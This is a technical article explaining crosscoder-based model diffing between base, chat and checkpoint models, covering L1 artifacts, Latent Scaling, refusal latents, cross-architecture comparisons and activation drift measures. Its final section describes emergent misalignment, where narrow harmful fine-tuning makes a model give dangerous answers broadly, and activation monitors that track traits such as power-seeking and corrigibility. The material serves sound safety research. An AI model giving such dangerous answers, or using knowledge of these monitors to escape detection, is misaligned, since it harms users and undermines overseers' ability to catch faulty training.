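A crosscoder learns one dictionary from a base model and a chat model at once, so it can include concepts that the base model's SAE lacks. Each latent has a separate direction in each model, and if only the chat model represents a concept, the latent's base direction should shrink to zero. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic research note that they ask readers to treat like results from a lab meeting.

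### One activation strength, two directions

Training a crosscoder means running the same text through both models and recording each token's activation at one layer of each, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder reads both vectors and computes a single activation strength for latent $j$,

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right),$$

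where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Two decoders then use the same strengths to rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

A crosscoder therefore treats a concept as the same in both models if it appears on the same inputs, even if the two models represent it with different directions. If chat tuning rotated the whole residual stream, the second decoder could learn the rotated directions. A refusal direction that changed during tuning should appear as one latent whose two decoder directions have low cosine similarity.

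The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

Lindsey and colleagues penalise the sum of the two directions' lengths, rather than the length of the single vector formed by joining them, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. The difference matters when one direction is short. If the chat direction has length 1, shortening the base direction from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the combined length only from 1.005 to 1. Penalising the sum keeps shrinking a short direction until it reaches zero, which makes latents that belong to one model easy to spot.

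To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. The relative norm difference is

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

It equals 1 if the base direction has no length, 0 if the chat direction has none, and 0.5 if they are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent chat-only if this value is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The cutoffs are looser than the names suggest, since a chat-only latent can still have a base direction nearly a fifth as long as its chat direction.

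### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three obvious clusters. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary. At face value, fine-tuning added and removed very little. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that were at odds with Claude's training. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand, and they couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

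Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the correlation was very low or negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. If chat tuning had moved the direction for refusal, this would be the group to search. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later studied similar but smaller models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that such latents often respond to one token in a specific context, which seems closer to vocabulary than to a broad concept.

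An open replication on Gemma 2 2B produced the same three clusters. Minder and colleagues reanalysed it and reported that 14,652 of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents were shared, 265 were chat-only and 98 were base-only. The chat-only group was therefore about 2.7 times the size of the base-only group, whereas the two had been almost equal in Claude.

### How the L1 penalty invents differences

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a latent look chat-only when the base model has the concept too. They call one of them complete shrinkage, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose a concept appears on the same tokens in both models, always at the same strength, and adds a vector of length $m$ to a model's activation. If $\hat m$ is the length of the crosscoder's copy of that vector, the loss for that model is

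$$(m-\hat m)^2 + \lambda\hat m.$$

The minimum lies at $\hat m = m - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $m$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, so the penalty shortens the longer copies by a fixed amount and sets the rest to zero. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept of length 1.5 in the chat model and 1 in the base model gets copies of length 0.5 and 0. Its relative norm difference is 1, so it counts as chat-only, although the base model represents it two thirds as strongly as the chat model. The base model's vector for the concept becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

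In latent decoupling, a crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models with two latents, one base-only and one chat-only. A single shared latent with activation strength $f$ and a direction of length 1 for each model incurs a penalty of $\lambda f(1+1)$. The two separate latents, each with strength $f$ and one direction of length 1, together incur the same penalty, $\lambda(f\cdot 1 + f\cdot 1)$. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

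It may even favour the split when a concept appears on partly different tokens in the two models. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for tokens where both models have the concept, one for tokens where only the base model has it, and one for tokens where only the chat model has it. A base-only and a chat-only latent can cover all three cases for the same penalty, which frees a dictionary entry for something else.

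Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in an L1 crosscoder that they trained on Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly activated on different text. In those cases, the chat model seems to have kept the base model's direction for a concept but applied it to different inputs, much like the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues described. A reader who saw only the relative norms would have concluded that one concept was deleted and another added.

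The same effect may explain why Claude's exclusive groups were so similar in size. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models that shared the same concepts, but made some concepts activate at different times in each model. The crosscoder represented these concepts as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for both models. They consider this a plausible but partial explanation.

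BatchTopK removes much of the incentive for both errors. It replaces the penalty on length with a rule that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of tokens, an average of $k$ per token, ranked by $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$. A selected latent incurs no penalty for a longer base direction, so a weak but real one can remain. The rule also discourages decoupling, because a pair of twins takes two of the $k$ places on a token, while a shared latent takes only one.

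### Latent Scaling

If the relative norm difference can be wrong, one needs another way to check whether the base model has a concept. Latent Scaling, which Minder and colleagues devised for this purpose, goes back to the activations. It takes a latent's chat direction and asks by what factor $\beta$ one should multiply the latent's contribution to match the base model's activations as closely as possible:

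$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The same calculation with $h^{\text{chat}}$ gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. A latent may match the base activations slightly just because its direction overlaps with another, and dividing by the chat value partly corrects for this.

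Replacing the activations in the formula with the crosscoder's errors or with its reconstructions shows which problem occurred. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all latents except $j$. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses $\hat h^{\text{base}}$ and $\hat h^{\text{chat}}$. In idealised cases, where no other concept interferes, they come out as follows:

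| Concept behind an apparently chat-only latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Present, but its base direction shrank to zero (lengths 1.5 and 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Present, and a base-only twin rebuilds it | 0 | 1 |

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These limits are fairly generous, and an intermediate ratio is ambiguous. For example, if $\nu = 0.3$, the base model may represent the concept at 30% strength whenever the latent activates, or at full strength 30% of the times it activates.

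### What remains after the correction

For the main comparison, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat. They repeated the comparison on two Llama pairs and on two chat or reasoning models that had been tuned further. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio exceeds 0.6.

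| Model pair | L1: latents only in the tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents only in the tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

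On Gemma, two thirds of the differences that the L1 crosscoder found weren't real. Changing the sparsity rule cut the base-only group even more sharply, from 1,437 latents to five, which leaves almost no sign that chat tuning deleted concepts. The chat model's activations are somewhat longer overall, which slightly raises the count of chat-only latents and lowers the count of base-only ones. The open replication on Gemma had also used L1, and Minder and colleagues found signs of both errors there, with shrinkage if anything worse than in their own L1 crosscoder.

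The 134 chat-only latents undercount what is specific to the chat model, though. By Latent Scaling, 979 latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 1.3% of its dictionary, have ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for L1. The norm cutoff gives few false positives with BatchTopK but misses most of the latents that are much weaker in the base model.

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders give different estimates of how many shared concepts changed direction. Under L1, 90% of the shared latents have a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, compared with 61% under BatchTopK. Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same two models, so this gap comes from the method. Until somebody explains it, a low cosine between a latent's two directions is weak evidence that training changed the concept's direction.

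The zeros in the last two rows fit the view that narrow fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its existing concepts. They would also appear if the training added concepts too rare or weak for the dictionary to capture. For the pair with more reinforcement learning, only two latents had ratios below 0.4, so a looser threshold barely changes the result.

### Refusals, false facts and personal questions

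Most of the 134 chat-only latents are easy to interpret, and several concern refusal. One activates strongly on a question about how to build a bomb and not at all on insults to French people. Another activates strongly on the insults but not on the bomb question, and responds to stereotypes about nationality or gender. A third, broader latent responds to the bomb question, the insults, and a question about whether sex should hurt. A fourth activates after the model has refused, even when the refusal makes no sense, such as declining to say where Paris is.

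Minder and colleagues tested the two narrow latents by adding their chat directions to the activations on the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the bomb latent, the model declined to give instructions for home cheesemaking and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, at five times its maximum observed strength, it warned against harmful stereotypes. Both responses then discussed cheese. The single refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues may therefore be the common effect of several triggers, each activated by a different kind of request.

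Other latents detect false statements by the user, missing information, requests for a summary, and how long an answer the user wants. The false-statement latent activates on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on a claim that it is in Paris. A latent for personal questions reaches an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?".

None of these latents is entirely absent from the base model by the test that Minder and colleagues propose. The reconstruction ratio is 0.22 for the bomb latent, 0.33 for the false statements and 0.43 for the personal questions. Some of this may be accidental overlap between directions. But the base model may also detect questions about the speaker's feelings in ordinary dialogue, and chat tuning may have made the concept stronger and tied it to the assistant. The latent for having refused has a ratio of only 0.06,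 so it is a better candidate for a concept new to the chat model.

Even with a ratio of zero, the crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an old one that now activates on different inputs. Minder and colleagues name this as a significant limitation of their work. A latent has one activation strength for both models, so if the chat model applies an old direction to new inputs, those inputs need a latent with no base direction, just as a new concept would. Comparing the chat direction with all the base directions in the dictionary can expose some cases of reuse. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent that closely matched the direction of a latent with a relative norm difference below 0.6, so simple reuse of a direction in the dictionary looks uncommon.

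### How much of the behaviour do the latents explain?

A latent can differ between two models without affecting what they write. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents,

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With no latents added, this is a hybrid of the base model's lower half and the chat model's upper half. The experiment therefore only measures differences that have arisen by the middle layer. If chat tuning changed how the upper half responds to the same activation, the hybrid has that change from the start.

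Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over 512 conversations. It closed 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each answer, the first nine measured. The gap at these tokens was more than three times the average over the whole answer, which makes sense if an answer's opening words largely decide whether it will be a refusal, a list or an apology. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they capture about the same amount of the difference between the models, but the L1 crosscoder mislabels which latents contain it.

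The labels matter when selecting latents. Minder and colleagues ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents by relative norm difference and split the highest 3,176 in half. The top half closed 50% of the gap in the early tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. When they ranked the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents the same way, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking those latents by Latent Scaling instead gave results almost as good as BatchTopK's.

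The contrast between 50% and 6% may be too large. Only 134 of those BatchTopK latents are chat-only, and the others have nonzero base directions. The formula adds their chat contribution without removing the base contribution already in $h^{\text{base}}$. If Minder and colleagues applied it as printed, they counted much of the bottom half's content twice, which could easily make a useful latent look useless.

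About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else, the result was as close to the chat model as when they used the better half of the latents, or slightly closer. Much of the difference between the two models by this layer seems to be in a few tokens per exchange.

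One possible explanation is that the chat model gathers information at the markers, such as whether the request is harmful, before starting its answer. Another is that the base model lacks a sensible representation of the markers because they rarely or never appeared in its pretraining data, so any meaningful chat-model activation there would look new. The open replication didn't use Gemma's official template, which Minder and colleagues suggest is one reason it had fewer chat-only latents. Training a crosscoder with plain-text labels in place of the markers and checking which refusal latents remain would help distinguish the two explanations.

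### The part that the dictionary misses

The reconstruction error does just as well at closing the gap, so the 59% figure doesn't show that the dictionary captured more than half of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error, the part of the chat activation that the dictionary failed to capture. Over full answers, this brought the output slightly closer to the chat model's than the chat reconstruction did. In the early tokens, the error did much worse, leaving more than twice as much divergence as the chat reconstruction.

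Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that the reconstruction and the error each close about 60% of the gap in KL divergence. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so covering half the distance between two activations would close about 75% of the gap. These results are what one would expect if the dictionary and its error held roughly equal shares of the difference.

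This affects any estimate of how many concepts chat tuning added, because the 134 latents come only from the part of the difference that the crosscoder could express. The rest might contain many more new concepts, small adjustments to thousands of old ones, or both. Minder and colleagues also examined only the middle layers of fairly small models and paid little attention to shared latents, which could have changed in strength or direction in important ways.

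Dumas and colleagues then trained a simpler model, an ordinary SAE, on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while its reconstruction error closed only 30%. When they kept only latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, the difference SAE still closed 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder closed 10% to 20%. A difference SAE with 2,304 latents in total performed nearly as well, so the advantage doesn't come from having more latents that pass the threshold. They concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for comparing models.

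The difference SAE can learn a latent for a change without showing what kind of change it is. The difference is proportional to $\phi$ whether tuning doubles the strength of an old concept with direction $\phi$ or adds a new concept with that direction. If tuning moves an old concept from $\phi$ to $\phi'$, the difference lies along $\phi'-\phi$, which may resemble neither direction. The method also requires the two models to have the same coordinates, so it suits a model and its descendant but not two unrelated models. A sensible procedure would use the difference SAE to find the changes, then classify each one by comparing it with the base model's directions and activations.

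### Why exclusive latents are crowded

Part of the crosscoder's weakness comes from a bias towards shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed it because the exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoders activated about ten times as often as shared ones, often on seemingly unrelated text. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a latent lowers reconstruction error by $g$ and incurs a penalty of $s$ for each model it serves. An exclusive latent then improves the loss by $g-s$, and a shared latent by $2(g-s)$. An exclusive latent therefore has to reduce the error more to earn its place, and one way to do that is to combine several concepts.

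Experiments on artificial data supported this explanation. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents activated about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents activated more often. The second, more crowded case is the relevant one because real models surely contain more concepts than any dictionary has entries.

BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model beats an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. When they removed the bias by choosing the strongest latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased and the number of chat-specific latents didn't rise. So the preference for shared latents hides some real differences but also prevents many false ones.

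To make exclusive latents easier to read, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a small group $S$ of latents that must have the same direction in both models, and charged them a lower penalty:

$$\sum_m \|h^m - \hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i\in S} f_i \|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i\in F} f_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|, \qquad \frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_F} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2.$$

Here $m$ runs over the two models, $S$ is a group of about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, and $F$ contains the rest. The latents in $S$ have a smaller sparsity penalty, so they can activate often and capture much of what the models have in common. This leaves less for the exclusive latents to capture, and they activate less often. In a comparison of a small Claude base model with a version tuned only to be helpful, most exclusive latents now represented a single concept, usually related to tools or chatbot behaviour. However,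 the two models still had similar numbers of exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that these latents might reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models compute.

### Comparing unrelated models

Another remedy is to reserve latents for each model in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does this with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs A's activations using only A's latents and the shared ones, and B's activations using only B's latents and the shared ones. Since A's latents have no direction in B, the training signal from B can't turn them into shared latents.

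On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with a lower sparsity penalty on shared latents. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts in the exclusive sections. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff for safety audits because they consider a missed difference worse than a false alarm there.

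They used the method on models from different developers. An ordinary crosscoder can also compare such models in principle, since it has a separate decoder for each. The main pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so they first matched activations that cover the same stretch of text. They found a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions among those reserved for Qwen. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Amplifying a Llama latent had a similar effect for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with a DeepSeek model, they found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they amplified it strongly, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They hadn't known about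 this difference beforehand, whereas earlier research had led them to look for the political ones.

A latent's place in a reserved section isn't evidence that its concept is exclusive to one model, because the design makes reserved latents exclusive whatever the models are like. If a model were compared with itself, the reserved latents would probably still learn concepts, the same ones on both sides. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately from the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. An AI judge then rated how similar the effects were. Reserved latents got the highest exclusivity score more often than the most lopsided latents of a standard crosscoder, and all the political and copyright latents got it.

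Even a latent that passes this test shows only that one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other. Llama may well also represent the Party's positions, but in a different form or spread over several directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this point, and say most of their exclusive latents don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the project, describes the method as a way to screen thousands of candidates, few of which may matter, and notes that nobody on the project had yet applied it to frontier models.

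The summary also reports that the Party latent appeared in all five runs and the American one in four. Three of the runs had different random seeds, and two had smaller reserved sections. Narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs, so a single run can easily miss a specific difference.

The dedicated design has so far worked less well for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror features, which are near-copies of one concept in both exclusive groups. Closely related models share almost all their features, which leaves few model-specific ones for the reserved latents to learn. Other researchers have adapted crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning (as in Delta-Crosscoder), to checkpoints from a single pretraining run, and to models trained with different preference methods.

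### Modelling the change in computation

A crosscoder at one layer describes the activations there, not the computation that produced them or what later layers do with them. Transcoder adapters, a proposal from 2026, aim at the computation. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a module's output from its input, where an SAE would rebuild the input itself. The adapter keeps the base model's MLP and adds a sparse set of latents to account for what the tuned MLP does differently:

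$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\text{tuned}}(h) \approx \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}(h) + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j.$$

Both MLPs receive the same input $h$. If their outputs match, the latents have no difference to account for, no matter how much earlier layers have changed the activations. An active latent therefore points to a change in this MLP. For instance, it could show that a signal for harmful content, already present in the base model, now causes the MLP to write something that leads to a refusal. A crosscoder can't detect this change in later layers, although the adapter covers only the MLPs and would miss a change in attention. An adapter latent doesn't have to represent a new concept. The pattern that activates it and the direction it writes may both come from the base model, with fine-tuning adding only the connection between them.

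## Checkpoint series: following a single training run

Comparing a base model with its chat version shows the total effect of the training in between. Comparing checkpoints saved throughout the run also shows when each change happened, how fast it was, whether the model took an indirect path to its final state, and whether later training undid earlier changes. For example, if a refusal latent is already at full strength after a tenth of the run, the rest of the run can't have created it.

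Developers would like to use a checkpoint series as an alarm, stopping a run to test the model when its activations drift too far. This requires a measure of drift that distinguishes harmful training from ordinary training.

### Distance, speed and path length

Let $X_t$ be the activations of checkpoint $t$ on a fixed set of inputs, and $d$ a distance such as $\|X-Y\|_F$. Three quantities describe the run:

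$$D_t = d(X_0, X_t), \qquad s_t = d(X_{t-1}, X_t), \qquad L_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i.$$

$D_t$ is the distance from the start, $s_t$ is the distance from the previous checkpoint, and $L_t$ is the length of the path so far. Suppose we track a model's average activation along two perpendicular directions:

| Checkpoint | Position | Distance from start | Distance from previous checkpoint | Path length |
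|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints gives a distance of 1, which may suggest that little happened, although the model moved 13 units in total. Real runs can also reverse earlier changes like this. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* starts from the observation that further training often easily reverses the effects of narrow fine-tuning.

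Path length is hard to interpret because it also counts jitter. Suppose a model takes 100 steps of length 1 in unrelated directions. The path length is 100, but the model ends up only about 10 from its start. If the developer saves a checkpoint only every ten steps, the measured path shrinks to about 32, although the training was identical. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) finds that the movement of the weights combines some coherent directions of learning with some random fluctuation. Path lengths are therefore comparable only between runs with the same checkpoint spacing, and preferably the same batch size and learning rate.

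### Which layers settle and which forget

The first studies of this kind looked at image classifiers. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer during training with the same layer at the end. They found that the lower layers reached their final form first, and proposed freezing layers from the bottom up to save computation. Since SVCCA ignores rotations and drops low-variance directions, a layer that had settled by this measure could still have been rotating or changing in those directions.

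In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks to recognise five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then the other five. Accuracy on the first five fell during the second task. CKA between each layer's representations before and after that task was high in the lower layers and much lower in the upper ones.

They used interventions to support the scores. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. Afterwards, resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of low layers helped far less. The upper layers were therefore the main source of forgetting in these networks. This may not hold for chat tuning, where Galichin and colleagues found strongly changed tokens at all depths.

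Large changes in the upper layers aren't always harmful, however. Ramasesh and colleagues describe a training method that avoids forgetting even when those layers change by an arbitrary amount. A simplified model, in which only the last layer learns the second task, shows how this is possible. One training step changes the output on an old input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x,x')\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},$$

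where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the sum runs over the new training inputs $x'$, and $\Theta(x,x')$ is the dot product of the network's features for the two inputs. If the old and new inputs have perpendicular features, every term is zero and the network forgets nothing, however far its weights move. An alarm that responds only to the size of the change would go off anyway.

### Expansion and contraction

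Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the number of directions a model effectively uses. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th main direction, their measure is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Two directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.38. RankMe can therefore rise because a weak direction has grown stronger, even if no new direction has appeared.

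RankMe was computed from last-token activations on web text for checkpoints of the open model families Pythia and OLMo. During pretraining the loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again. During the first fall, while the learning rate was still increasing, the models produced repetitive text. RankMe then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the second fall.

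Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small linear model. The final contraction appeared only when some tokens were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. So an alarm based on RankMe would go off during normal pretraining.

They also deleted directions from fully trained models and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. Removing the ten strongest directions changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to between 16% and 23%, no better than guessing among four options. CKA gives the strongest directions by far the most weight, so it may mostly track directions that this task doesn't need.

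Li and colleagues also examined post-training in Tülu 3.1, a chat model built from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. RankMe rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. The RLVR model solved more competition maths problems than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but fewer with 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. The stages also used different data and came in a fixed order, so this series can't show that the training objective caused the fall in RankMe.

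### Latents that come and go

RankMe doesn't show which concepts a model gains or loses. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for these changes by training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints of the same pretraining run. They used the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters.

They tested subject–verb agreement, such as whether a model prefers "have" to "has" after "The octopi". They chose checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or in the activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off. They therefore compared its checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

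To find out whether a checkpoint relies on latent $j$, they estimate what would happen if its activation were zero. Let

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong word}) - \log p(\text{right word}).$$

The indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_j$ is the value of $m$ without the latent minus its value with it, so a positive effect means that the latent helps the model choose the right word. Running the model again for each of 16,384 latents would be slow, so they approximate the effect from gradients. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) of latent $j$ at checkpoint $c$ is then

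$$\mathrm{RelIE}_j^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_j^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_j^{c'}|}.$$

If two checkpoints have effects of 0.3 and 0.1, their RelIE values are 0.75 and 0.25. Unlike the lengths of a latent's decoder directions, RelIE also depends on how the later layers use the latent, so it can detect a change in how those layers respond to a concept.

These are some of the latents they found in Pythia:

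| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

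The early checkpoint relies more on particular words and word endings, while the later ones rely more on grammatical categories. Much of this shift came after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off. A model can evidently keep changing how it solves a task long after its score has stopped changing. An alarm based on new latents would have gone off here, although the tested behaviour had not changed.

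BLOOM's latents became less specific to single languages during training. Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important latents for each language also mattered for others. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose well above its original level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared less with the other languages throughout.

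RelIE predicted the measured effect of deleting latents better than decoder lengths did in most comparisons, though the lengths did slightly better in a few OLMo tests. In one Pythia test, RelIE's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.93, compared with 0.32 for decoder lengths. This mainly confirms that the gradient approximation works, since RelIE estimates the same quantity.

RelIE uses absolute values, so it can hide a reversal. A latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next has a RelIE of 0.5 at both, which looks like stability. Errors in the crosscoder also affect RelIE. Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which produced many falsely exclusive latents in the comparisons by Minder and colleagues. A latent with no direction at a checkpoint cannot have an effect there, so some of the "new" latents may be old concepts that different latents represented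 earlier. Latent Scaling would help check for this.

Bayazit and colleagues report somewhat weaker reconstruction when checkpoints lie far apart in training, but distance may not be the cause. Replacing activations with the crosscoder's copies raised the later checkpoint's loss by 0.18 for the Pythia pair at 1 and 4 billion tokens, and by 0.48 for the pair at 4 and 286 billion. But in that second pair, the loss of the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens rose by only 0.15, less than the 0.18 in the closer pair. OLMo's checkpoint at 33 billion tokens was also reconstructed better when paired with the more distant of two checkpoints. More fully trained checkpoints seem harder to reconstruct, partly because, as Bayazit and colleagues point out, a barely trained model has a high loss to begin with. Distance may matter more for unused latents. OLMo's crosscoder had none for the pair at 4 and 33 billion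 tokens, but 425 for the pair at 33 billion and 3 trillion.

### Monitoring for emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from activations at each checkpoint, without generating and grading answers.

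They first computed a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, each is a difference of means, computed from the original model's activations under system prompts that express the trait and system prompts that oppose it. At every checkpoint, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. They then used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

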